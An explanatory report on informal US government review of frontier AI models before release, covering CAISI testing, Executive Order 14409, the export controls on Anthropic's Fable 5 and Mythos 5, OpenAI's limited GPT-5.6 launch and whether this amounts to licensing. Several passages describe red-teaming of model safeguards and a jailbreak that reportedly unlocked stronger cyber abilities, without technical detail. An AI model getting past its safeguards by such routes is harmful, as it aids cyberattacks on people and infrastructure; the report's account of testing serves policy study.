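# Informal Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release, Under American Administrative Law

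## How the United States came to review AI models before release

In pre-release review, the United States government tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or discusses its launch with the developer, before the model's public release. The practice began in 2024 as a research arrangement between two companies and a small institute inside the Commerce Department. By the autumn of 2026, the president had issued an order supporting it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, had a leading role, and the White House had declined to publish the written framework for it. No statute establishes the review, and Congress has not required developers to submit their models or given any agency the power to license them.

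Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. A single model can draft a contract, answer chemistry questions and find faults in computer code. The main reason for testing such a model is that its developer does not know in advance everything it can do. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

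People disagree about how much control the review gives the government. When President Trump signed the order in June 2026, the White House called the process voluntary and, as PBS reported, wrote on social media: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". That statement denies only oversight of *all* new models, which leaves open oversight of some. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has sued to see the framework, wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials now decide whose models may be released and who may use them.

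### What a pre-release test involves

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the testing that developers agree to. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Developers give CAISI's evaluators access to models they have trained but not yet released.

Evaluators often receive a model that differs somewhat from the one customers will get. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and filters block some questions and answers. These safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the underlying ability. That ability matters because users regularly find ways around refusals after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers therefore "frequently"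 supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

The evaluators then set the model tasks. For cyber risk, they might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it. For biological risk, they might ask it to correct a failing laboratory procedure of the kind needed to make a pathogen. They compare the results with those of earlier models and, where they can, of human experts. In other tests, they leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. In the autumn of 2024, American and British government evaluators jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, looking at biology, cyber operations, software development and the safeguards. The American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using tricks that were already public.

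The findings go to the developer in private. NIST's announcements mention feedback and "voluntary product improvements", but no pass mark or consequence for a bad result. On paper, then, the developer decides what to fix and when to launch.

Outsiders know little about the standards the evaluators apply. In Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of the newer agreements, Devin Lynch, a former director in the White House's cyber office, argued that CAISI would have to publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. That information matters because a score on a hacking task can't be interpreted without knowing who might attack what, and how much the model would help them.

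### The agreements, from 2024 to May 2026

After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release. It would work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, which means a company could have skipped a test it had agreed to without breaking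 the law.

Trump revoked Biden's order early in his second term, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". The institute continued testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says it had been expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI development. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place.

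On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. The new agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. Evaluators from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts, and testing may happen in classified settings. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

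By then, NIST reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this figure directly after describing tests both before and after release, and did not break it down, so it does not show that the government had tested 40 models before launch.

The May agreements came as the White House was changing its position. Cybersecurity Dive attributed the change to Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly, and reported that officials were considering mandatory reviews of all new models. The measure Trump signed four weeks later did not require reviews of all new models.

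### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the departments under him. It binds private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives it that force. This order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer networks and prosecuting hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

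The order gave the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, 60 days from 2 June to produce a benchmark and a framework. They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary acting through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which NIST had described only a month earlier as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. It therefore shifted responsibility toward the security agencies.

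**Section 3(a)** requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The definition considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test the model by agreement.

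The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order is somewhat unclear about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a given model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) interprets the order as giving the NSA the final say over which models qualify, which is the more practical reading. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the order on the whole, told PBS he was concerned by how vague it is about how the government will choose models to scrutinize.

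Under Section 3(b), the agencies must work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Its terms are all permissive, setting out what developers "would be able to" do. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It may also work with the government to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

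It is easy to misread the 30 days as a limit on how long the government can delay a public launch. The period runs back from the release to trusted partners, which is an earlier event. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October. Government access could start on 1 September. The public might get the model in mid-October or at Christmas, because the order has no limit on the stage in between. (An earlier draft, which Trump withdrew in May, reportedly had 90 days in place of 30.)

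The order also does not define "trusted partner". Section 2 suggests the purpose, since it directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. The idea is to give defenders time to find and fix security flaws in their systems before attackers have the same model. This requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, and under section 3(b) the government shares in that decision.

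**Section 3(c)**, the disclaimer, bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, wrote that the order "explicitly forbids" mandatory licensing, which overstates the clause. It does not stop an official from using a licensing power found elsewhere, and section 5(a) expressly preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department. Nor does the clause address a developer that waits for officials' informal approval when nothing formally requires it to.

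Arnold & Porter noted another gap in the order, which does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out. The firm thought this could allow agencies to create incentives for taking part, and advised developers to watch for them, particularly in government purchasing.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. This is a standard provision in most executive orders. If the government kept a model for 50 days, or an official leaked its details, the developer could not sue under the order's 30-day limit or its promise of confidentiality and would have to rely on some other law.

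### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would come in to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. The White House still had no plan to release the framework.

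Outsiders know the framework's contents only through reporters' sources. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that it covers models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Developers run closed models on their own machines and give customers remote access, while anyone can download the working parts of an open model. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A source quoted in the same article said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

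The government had still not released the document in the autumn. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of the start of December 2026, the latest official statement was a letter of 30 October in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI disputes, summarised the letter and its index in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It reported that the government holds a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and is withholding all of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

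The index lists 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, the earliest from 25 June. Officials were therefore deciding who could use a covered model more than a month before they had finished the document that sets out how to make those decisions.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a separate, short accord on the control of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its terms: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The companies police themselves, with no role for government testers. The accord creates no legal requirement,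 though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start".

### The law that governs agencies

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, as the Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The president draws some authority directly from the Constitution, chiefly over the armed forces and foreign relations, but that authority does not obviously include a general power to decide which software a company may sell. NIST conducts laboratory research and writes standards, but it does not police products.

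The legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or persuading Congress to pass a new one. It also argued that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to do so. If that is right, the administration made the framework voluntary at least partly because it had to.

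When an agency does have power, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how the agency uses it. The Act distinguishes rules from orders. A rule is a general statement for the future. To make one that binds the public, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, and explain its final choice. This process often takes a year or more. An order settles a particular case, such as one firm's permit application. The procedure for issuing an order varies with the underlying statute, but the order applies to a named party, who can usually find out what the agency decided and contest it.

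An agency can issue guidance on how it understands the law, or how it expects to act, without inviting comments, because guidance does not bind anyone. Voluntary standards work in much the same way. In 2014, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, a set of recommendations for managing security risks. As Liu recounts, a 2017 executive order then required federal agencies to report on how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. The framework remains optional for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

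A court can set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. It normally hears a case only after final agency action, meaning a decision that ends the agency's process and has legal consequences. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" for this purpose, so a developer could not use the APA to challenge the president's order itself and would have to challenge something that the NSA or the Commerce Department did. The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the duty to take public comments, and the government might well invoke that exception because the NSA has such a large part in the programme.

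If the Commerce Department told every AI developer to submit its models 30 days before launch, that would be a rule, and the department would need a statute and a round of public comment. If it told one company to hold back one model, that would be an order. A published note on what officials hope developers will do would be guidance. Suppose instead that an official phones a chief executive and says the White House would be more comfortable with a launch in three weeks. The call is not a rule and is hard to describe as guidance or an order, but the company may still wait the three weeks.

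### Britain and the European Union

Britain, like the United States, relies on voluntary review. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release with developers' consent and has no statutory power to demand access. The European Union imposes binding duties. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the developer does its own testing and does not need a licence or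 other official approval to put a model on the market.

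## When a voluntary review works as a licence

Executive Order 14409 describes its review as voluntary. Within four weeks, however, Anthropic had shut down two models because it had no export licence for them, and OpenAI had held back new models at officials' request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a licence.

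### What counts as a licence

The APA defines a licence broadly. Section 551(8), as given on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, covers any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". Section 551(9) defines licensing as the agency's process for granting, refusing, renewing, suspending, revoking, limiting or placing conditions on a licence. Neither definition requires a formal certificate or a statute that makes the permission compulsory. If the Commerce Department emailed a developer to say that its model was clear for launch, the email might well be a licence under the APA.

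Treating the review as a licence might not help the developer much, though. The Act's definition of a licence covers some permissions that no firm legally needs, but section 558(c) obliges an agency to finish its proceedings within a reasonable time only when someone applies for a licence "required by law". No statute requires general permission to release an AI model. The permission must also come from an agency, and courts don't treat every White House office as one.

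How the permission works in practice matters more to a firm. A working licensing system has four parts: the firm must wait before it acts, an official decides whether it may go ahead, the official can attach conditions, and a firm that goes ahead without consent faces a penalty.

New medicines are a familiar example of licensing. A manufacturer may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and selling it without approval is a crime. The approval also specifies what the drug is for and what the label must say. A licensing system could work without such conditions, but it must make applicants wait for a decision and penalize those who go ahead without approval.

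Many government schemes have some of these parts without being licences. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. After that, they may complete the merger without anyone's consent unless a court stops them. Voluntary product certification has a decision but no penalty. If a laboratory refuses to put its safety mark on a kettle, the manufacturer may still sell it.

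In de facto licensing, no statute punishes a firm for acting without consent, so the pressure to seek consent must come from another source. Suppose a town official has no say over when shops open but can send in fire inspectors. A shopkeeper who knows this may wait for the official's approval before opening. The shopkeeper is then in much the same position as if the law required a licence, though no such law exists.

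### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

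Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had told Anthropic they would treat Fable's launch as the first trial of the new order. Neither account describes Anthropic asking for permission to launch, or officials giving it. The Cato Institute later wrote that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe, but the company's statement mentions only the testing.

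After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials about it, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was and what happened next. Fox Business, which spoke to administration officials, reported that the technique gave Fable users the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding and said the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. The official also said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

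A source close to Anthropic told the same reporters that there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said that the first call included no details of the problem, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic said the technique had found a small number of minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, reports that in one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It adds that every other model the company tried, including several much weaker ones, could do the same.

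This account rests on Anthropic's own tests, and the company has an obvious interest in it. But the government does not appear to have published a competing analysis, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department to act.

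The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lawyers dispute whether export law allows such a requirement.

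American customers could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut both models down for everyone, three days after Fable's release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners listed in an annex and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence, and neither did Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not extend these exemptions to Fable.

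The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had worked with officials on an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. Anthropic said the improved classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

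Anthropic also promised that when a future model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, government evaluators will get access to the model and its safeguards before broad release, and the company's technical staff will work alongside them. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government tests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic "has agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" and to collaborate on future releases. Lutnick also posted that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

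It is unclear whether officials required the promises as a condition of Fable's return or Anthropic offered them to improve the relationship. Anthropic presents them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Either way, the company committed to more pre-release testing while it was negotiating to get two models back on the market, so it is hard to treat the commitment as voluntary in the way the 2024 agreement was.

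In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the letter did not follow such a process.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the model since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Officials had already seen a preview of what GPT-5.6 could do. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

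OpenAI then received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to give the models at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick advised Altman against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off. It also reported that Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be approving access "customer by customer".

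OpenAI announced the limited launch on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 20 partners got access. The announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording is weaker than the memo's, because a company can share a list of names without giving anyone a veto over it.

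OpenAI also objected to the arrangement while complying with it. The company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman was blunter on social media, calling it bad news that the model was launching in preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

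However, OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly in the announcement. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the series, did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its internal safety framework. But benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and the company cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Altman gives the government's request as the only reason for the limited preview in his post, while the announcement makes it look more like a joint decision.

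The wide release followed about 12 days later. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The White House denied this, saying it had neither approved nor disapproved the company's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that there would be things to improve next time.

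### How the cases compare with a licence

The table sets these two cases beside an ordinary CAISI evaluation in which officials test a model and ask for nothing more.

| | CAISI evaluation alone | GPT-5.6, 26 June to about 8 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The developer chooses its launch date | General release waits about 12 days | Foreign nationals lose access, and in practice so does everyone else |
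| Decision | None; the findings go to the developer | Officials reportedly approve each customer; the White House denies approving the release | The commerce secretary decides |
| Conditions | Suggestions only | A small group of partners, with names going to officials | A list of permitted users for Mythos; a new safeguard and promises before Fable returns |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | None announced | Fines and prison under export law |

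A CAISI evaluation on its own has none of the four parts. Developers may delay a launch to fix what the testers find, but that is their choice. The testing of Fable before 9 June seems to have worked similarly. Anthropic let the government attack the safeguards and then launched, apparently without needing anyone's consent to the date.

Fable and Mythos were in a different position after 12 June. The Commerce Department imposed a formal licence requirement in writing and cited a statute, so "de facto licensing" describes it poorly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The APA also lists the "requirement" of a licence as a sanction, alongside fines and seizures of property. Officials then ended the requirement in stages. There is no public sign that they granted Anthropic a licence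 in the ordinary way, but they still gave permission when they exempted a list of named partners.

The letter covered only foreign nationals, so Americans lost access as a side effect and not because the department required it. The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order did not apply to the letter, because the department relied on export law.

GPT-5.6 is the harder case. The public waited for the models, and OpenAI accepted a restriction on who could use them in the meantime. The evidence that officials made the decision is reasonably good but mostly second-hand: a leaked memo, an anonymous source's account of what Lutnick wanted, and Axios' description of a green light. The White House's denial is evidence against it, but denying that officials approved the release is not quite the same as denying that they approved the customers in the preview. The government's earliest message identifying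 trusted partners also dates from 25 June, the day before the preview began.

There is no public evidence that an official told OpenAI it would face a penalty if it launched anyway. OpenAI had not received an export letter, and without one it was as free legally to launch GPT-5.6 as Anthropic had been to launch Fable on 9 June. The argument that GPT-5.6 needed a licence in practice therefore depends on what OpenAI had reason to fear.

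### Releases since the summer

Both cases happened before officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August, so they may be a poor guide to how the review works now. The releases since then are more relevant, but much less is known about them.

Google released two leading models in stages. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to approved cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program and opened it more widely on 13 October (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October for a group of cyber defenders, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google said the limited stage was meant to gather feedback and refine the safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*).

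Carbon seems to have gone through some form of government review. The only report of this, *Gemini 4 Carbon* from the small software directory TrustList, relays Google's statement that it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing process. Neither TrustList nor the press coverage reports the review's outcome, or suggests that officials chose the defenders or set the date of the wider launch.

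Three cases are too few to tell whether the government influenced the length of the limited stage. It lasted 13 days for each of Google's models and about 12 for GPT-5.6, which might reflect a common official timetable or, equally, the time a developer needs to collect feedback from a few dozen organisations. Developers also had their own reasons for releasing models in stages. Anthropic had held back an earlier version of Mythos in April, two months before the order.

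Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards allowed it to offer the model to all users, while organisations that want Mythos can apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes. Under its June promises, Anthropic should have given the government early access if the model materially advanced the frontier in an area relevant to national security. No outcome of any such review appears to be public, and there seems to be no public information about whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was reviewed at all.

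There is no known case since July of officials blocking a model or asking a developer to restrict one. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that every frontier model now needs the government's consent. A developer could privately agree to change a model or its launch date before announcing anything, and the public would see only an ordinary release.

### The argument that this is de facto licensing

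The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both consider the review a licensing system. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but says that together the steps amount to one. Cato calls the review "a licensing system in disguise" and compares it unfavourably with the FDA.

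Their argument has roughly three premises: the government sets the standards models must meet, it decides who may use a model and when, and companies go along because they fear the consequences of refusing.

The claim about standards is the weakest. The order's cyber capability threshold only determines which models are covered, not which are safe enough to release. Cato makes almost the opposite complaint, that nobody knows what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and this seems closer to the truth. But the overall argument doesn't need a standard, because an official who gives or withholds consent on a whim is still running a licensing system, even if it is a bad one.

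The claim about who decides is much stronger. Lutnick decided which organisations could have Mythos, and he has said that the government approved Fable. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is the memo about approving customers one by one. (Choosing the early users also creates an obvious risk of favouritism.) The claim is harder to support for the autumn releases, because little is public about the government's part in them.

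Most of the disagreement is about why companies comply. Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic serve as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", and he points out that OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after they took effect. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the letter to Anthropic, so its cooperation didn't begin with a threat. The letter may have changed how far OpenAI cooperated. Altman's post shows that the company gave up a planned open launch because the government asked, but not whether it would have refused the same request before the letter.

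Anthropic let the government test Fable before the launch and lost the model anyway. Cato concludes from Anthropic's experience that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but that doesn't follow, because Anthropic hadn't refused them.

A better reading is that the penalty followed a disagreement about a request. Officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down or fix it, thought the response was too slow, and imposed a licence requirement. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business described the controls this way, and people in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House reportedly felt that Anthropic could have avoided them by engaging more deeply. A developer who believed this would conclude that submitting to tests offers little protection and that it should quickly do what officials ask. This version of the premise fits the GPT-5.6 case better than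 Cato's does, because OpenAI had already shown officials the model and was deciding whether to accept a request.

Another possible explanation for the letter's severity is the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress and Gizmodo both mention this dispute as a reason to doubt the official account. If hostility toward one company explains the letter, other developers have less reason to expect the same treatment, at least while they remain on good terms with the administration. But a company that has to stay on good terms with officials to launch a product isn't entirely free to refuse them either.

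A legal note on Mondaq makes the more modest claim that taking part in the review may be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. This is plausible, but a developer might have to submit every model for testing and still be free to launch when it chose, just as restaurants must admit health inspectors but don't need their approval for each new dish. The think tanks' argument also depends on developers having to wait for a favourable answer before launching.

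### The administration's reply

The administration replies that participation is voluntary. That is true of the order's text, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of formal licensing or required preclearance. But the critics accept that the order doesn't require a licence, and their claim is about what officials do. The White House has also answered that claim more directly, by stating that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. This conflicts with the reports of approval for each GPT-5.6 customer. A similar statement about Fable would be hard to reconcile with Lutnick's own use of the word "approve".

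The other reply is that the government steps in because of what a model can do. The source who described the GPT-5.6 request to Axios said that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration was not suddenly becoming stricter. OpenAI's own test results give this some support. It reported that Sol was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output, so a government that worried about Mythos had a consistent reason to worry about Sol.

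The capability explanation fits other facts less well. OpenAI's preview also restricted Terra and Luna, two cheaper models that did not advance the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI may have bundled the three models for its own convenience, so this doesn't prove that officials went beyond their stated concern. The Fable case is harder to explain. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, then the capability shown in the report did not set Fable apart, yet the government left the other models alone. Officials could reasonably answer that a jailbreak matters more on a model whose safeguards restrict much greater capabilities, but that is an argument about risk, not demonstrated capability.

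Even if officials select models for review only by capability, the review may still be a licence. Licensing requirements usually depend on risk. The FDA, for example, requires approval for new drugs but not for most foods, and drug approval is still mandatory. Selecting models by capability is a good answer to the charge that officials act arbitrarily or target companies they dislike, but it doesn't settle whether a developer with a sufficiently capable model may refuse the review.

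### Telling a request from a condition

The most direct evidence of whether the review is voluntary would come from a developer refusing a request to delay a covered model. If the developer launched on its planned date and suffered no consequences, the request would have been voluntary. If it received an export letter the next morning, agreeing to the delay would look like a condition of release. No developer is publicly known to have refused since the order. The closest case is the phone call asking Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The government says Anthropic dismissed its concerns before receiving the export letter. Anthropic says it never refused, which would suggest that even hesitating can bring a penalty.

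It would also help to know whether officials ever struck a name from a developer's list of partners, and what the developer did next. If OpenAI sent the government 20 names and gave all 20 access without waiting for a reply, it was informing the government. If officials removed three names and OpenAI dropped all three, the government was deciding who got access. Altman's memo suggests that the government approved the list, while the public announcement suggests that it was only informed. The messages that the government is withholding in Protect Democracy's lawsuit could show which is right, partly through their wording. An official who writes "we have no concerns about these companies" is giving an opinion, while one who writes "you may now give access to these companies" seems to assume a power to forbid it.

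We can also ask what the company thought would happen if it refused. OpenAI said complying was the strongest path to broader availability. It may have meant that a cautious start would build confidence in the model, or that officials could otherwise have kept it off the market longer. Internal records from the week of 24 June would probably show which. A company's fears aren't conclusive, since it may fear something officials never intended, and First Amendment law has its own test for when official pressure becomes coercion. But if OpenAI's lawyers were discussing an export letter of their own that week, the claim that its choice was voluntary would be much weaker.

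Comparing similar models from different developers would also help. If two models have about the same cyber capability and only one developer takes part in the review, officials who care about capability should be equally concerned about both. An export letter sent only to the developer outside the review would suggest that the government was punishing non-participation. Outsiders would find this comparison difficult because the benchmark is classified and the government has not published a list of covered models.

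The absence of penalties since June is weaker evidence that the requests are harmless than it might appear. Developers might accept harmless requests because complying takes little effort, but they would also accept requests that carried a serious threat, and nobody would be penalized in either case.

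## The legal powers behind the request

On the day the Commerce Department sent its export letter to Anthropic, an official said the administration had done so after failing to get the company to pause the release of its latest models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. But if the official is right, the government asked for something it couldn't order and then used a power that Congress had granted for another purpose. A developer considering declining the next request will want to know whether officials can lawfully do that again, and what else they could do.

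### No statute covers the release itself

Congress has passed statutes that give agencies the job of approving new drugs, new types of airliner and many kinds of radio equipment before they reach the market. No statute does this for AI models, and none of the agencies involved in pre-release review can forbid a company to put software on the market.

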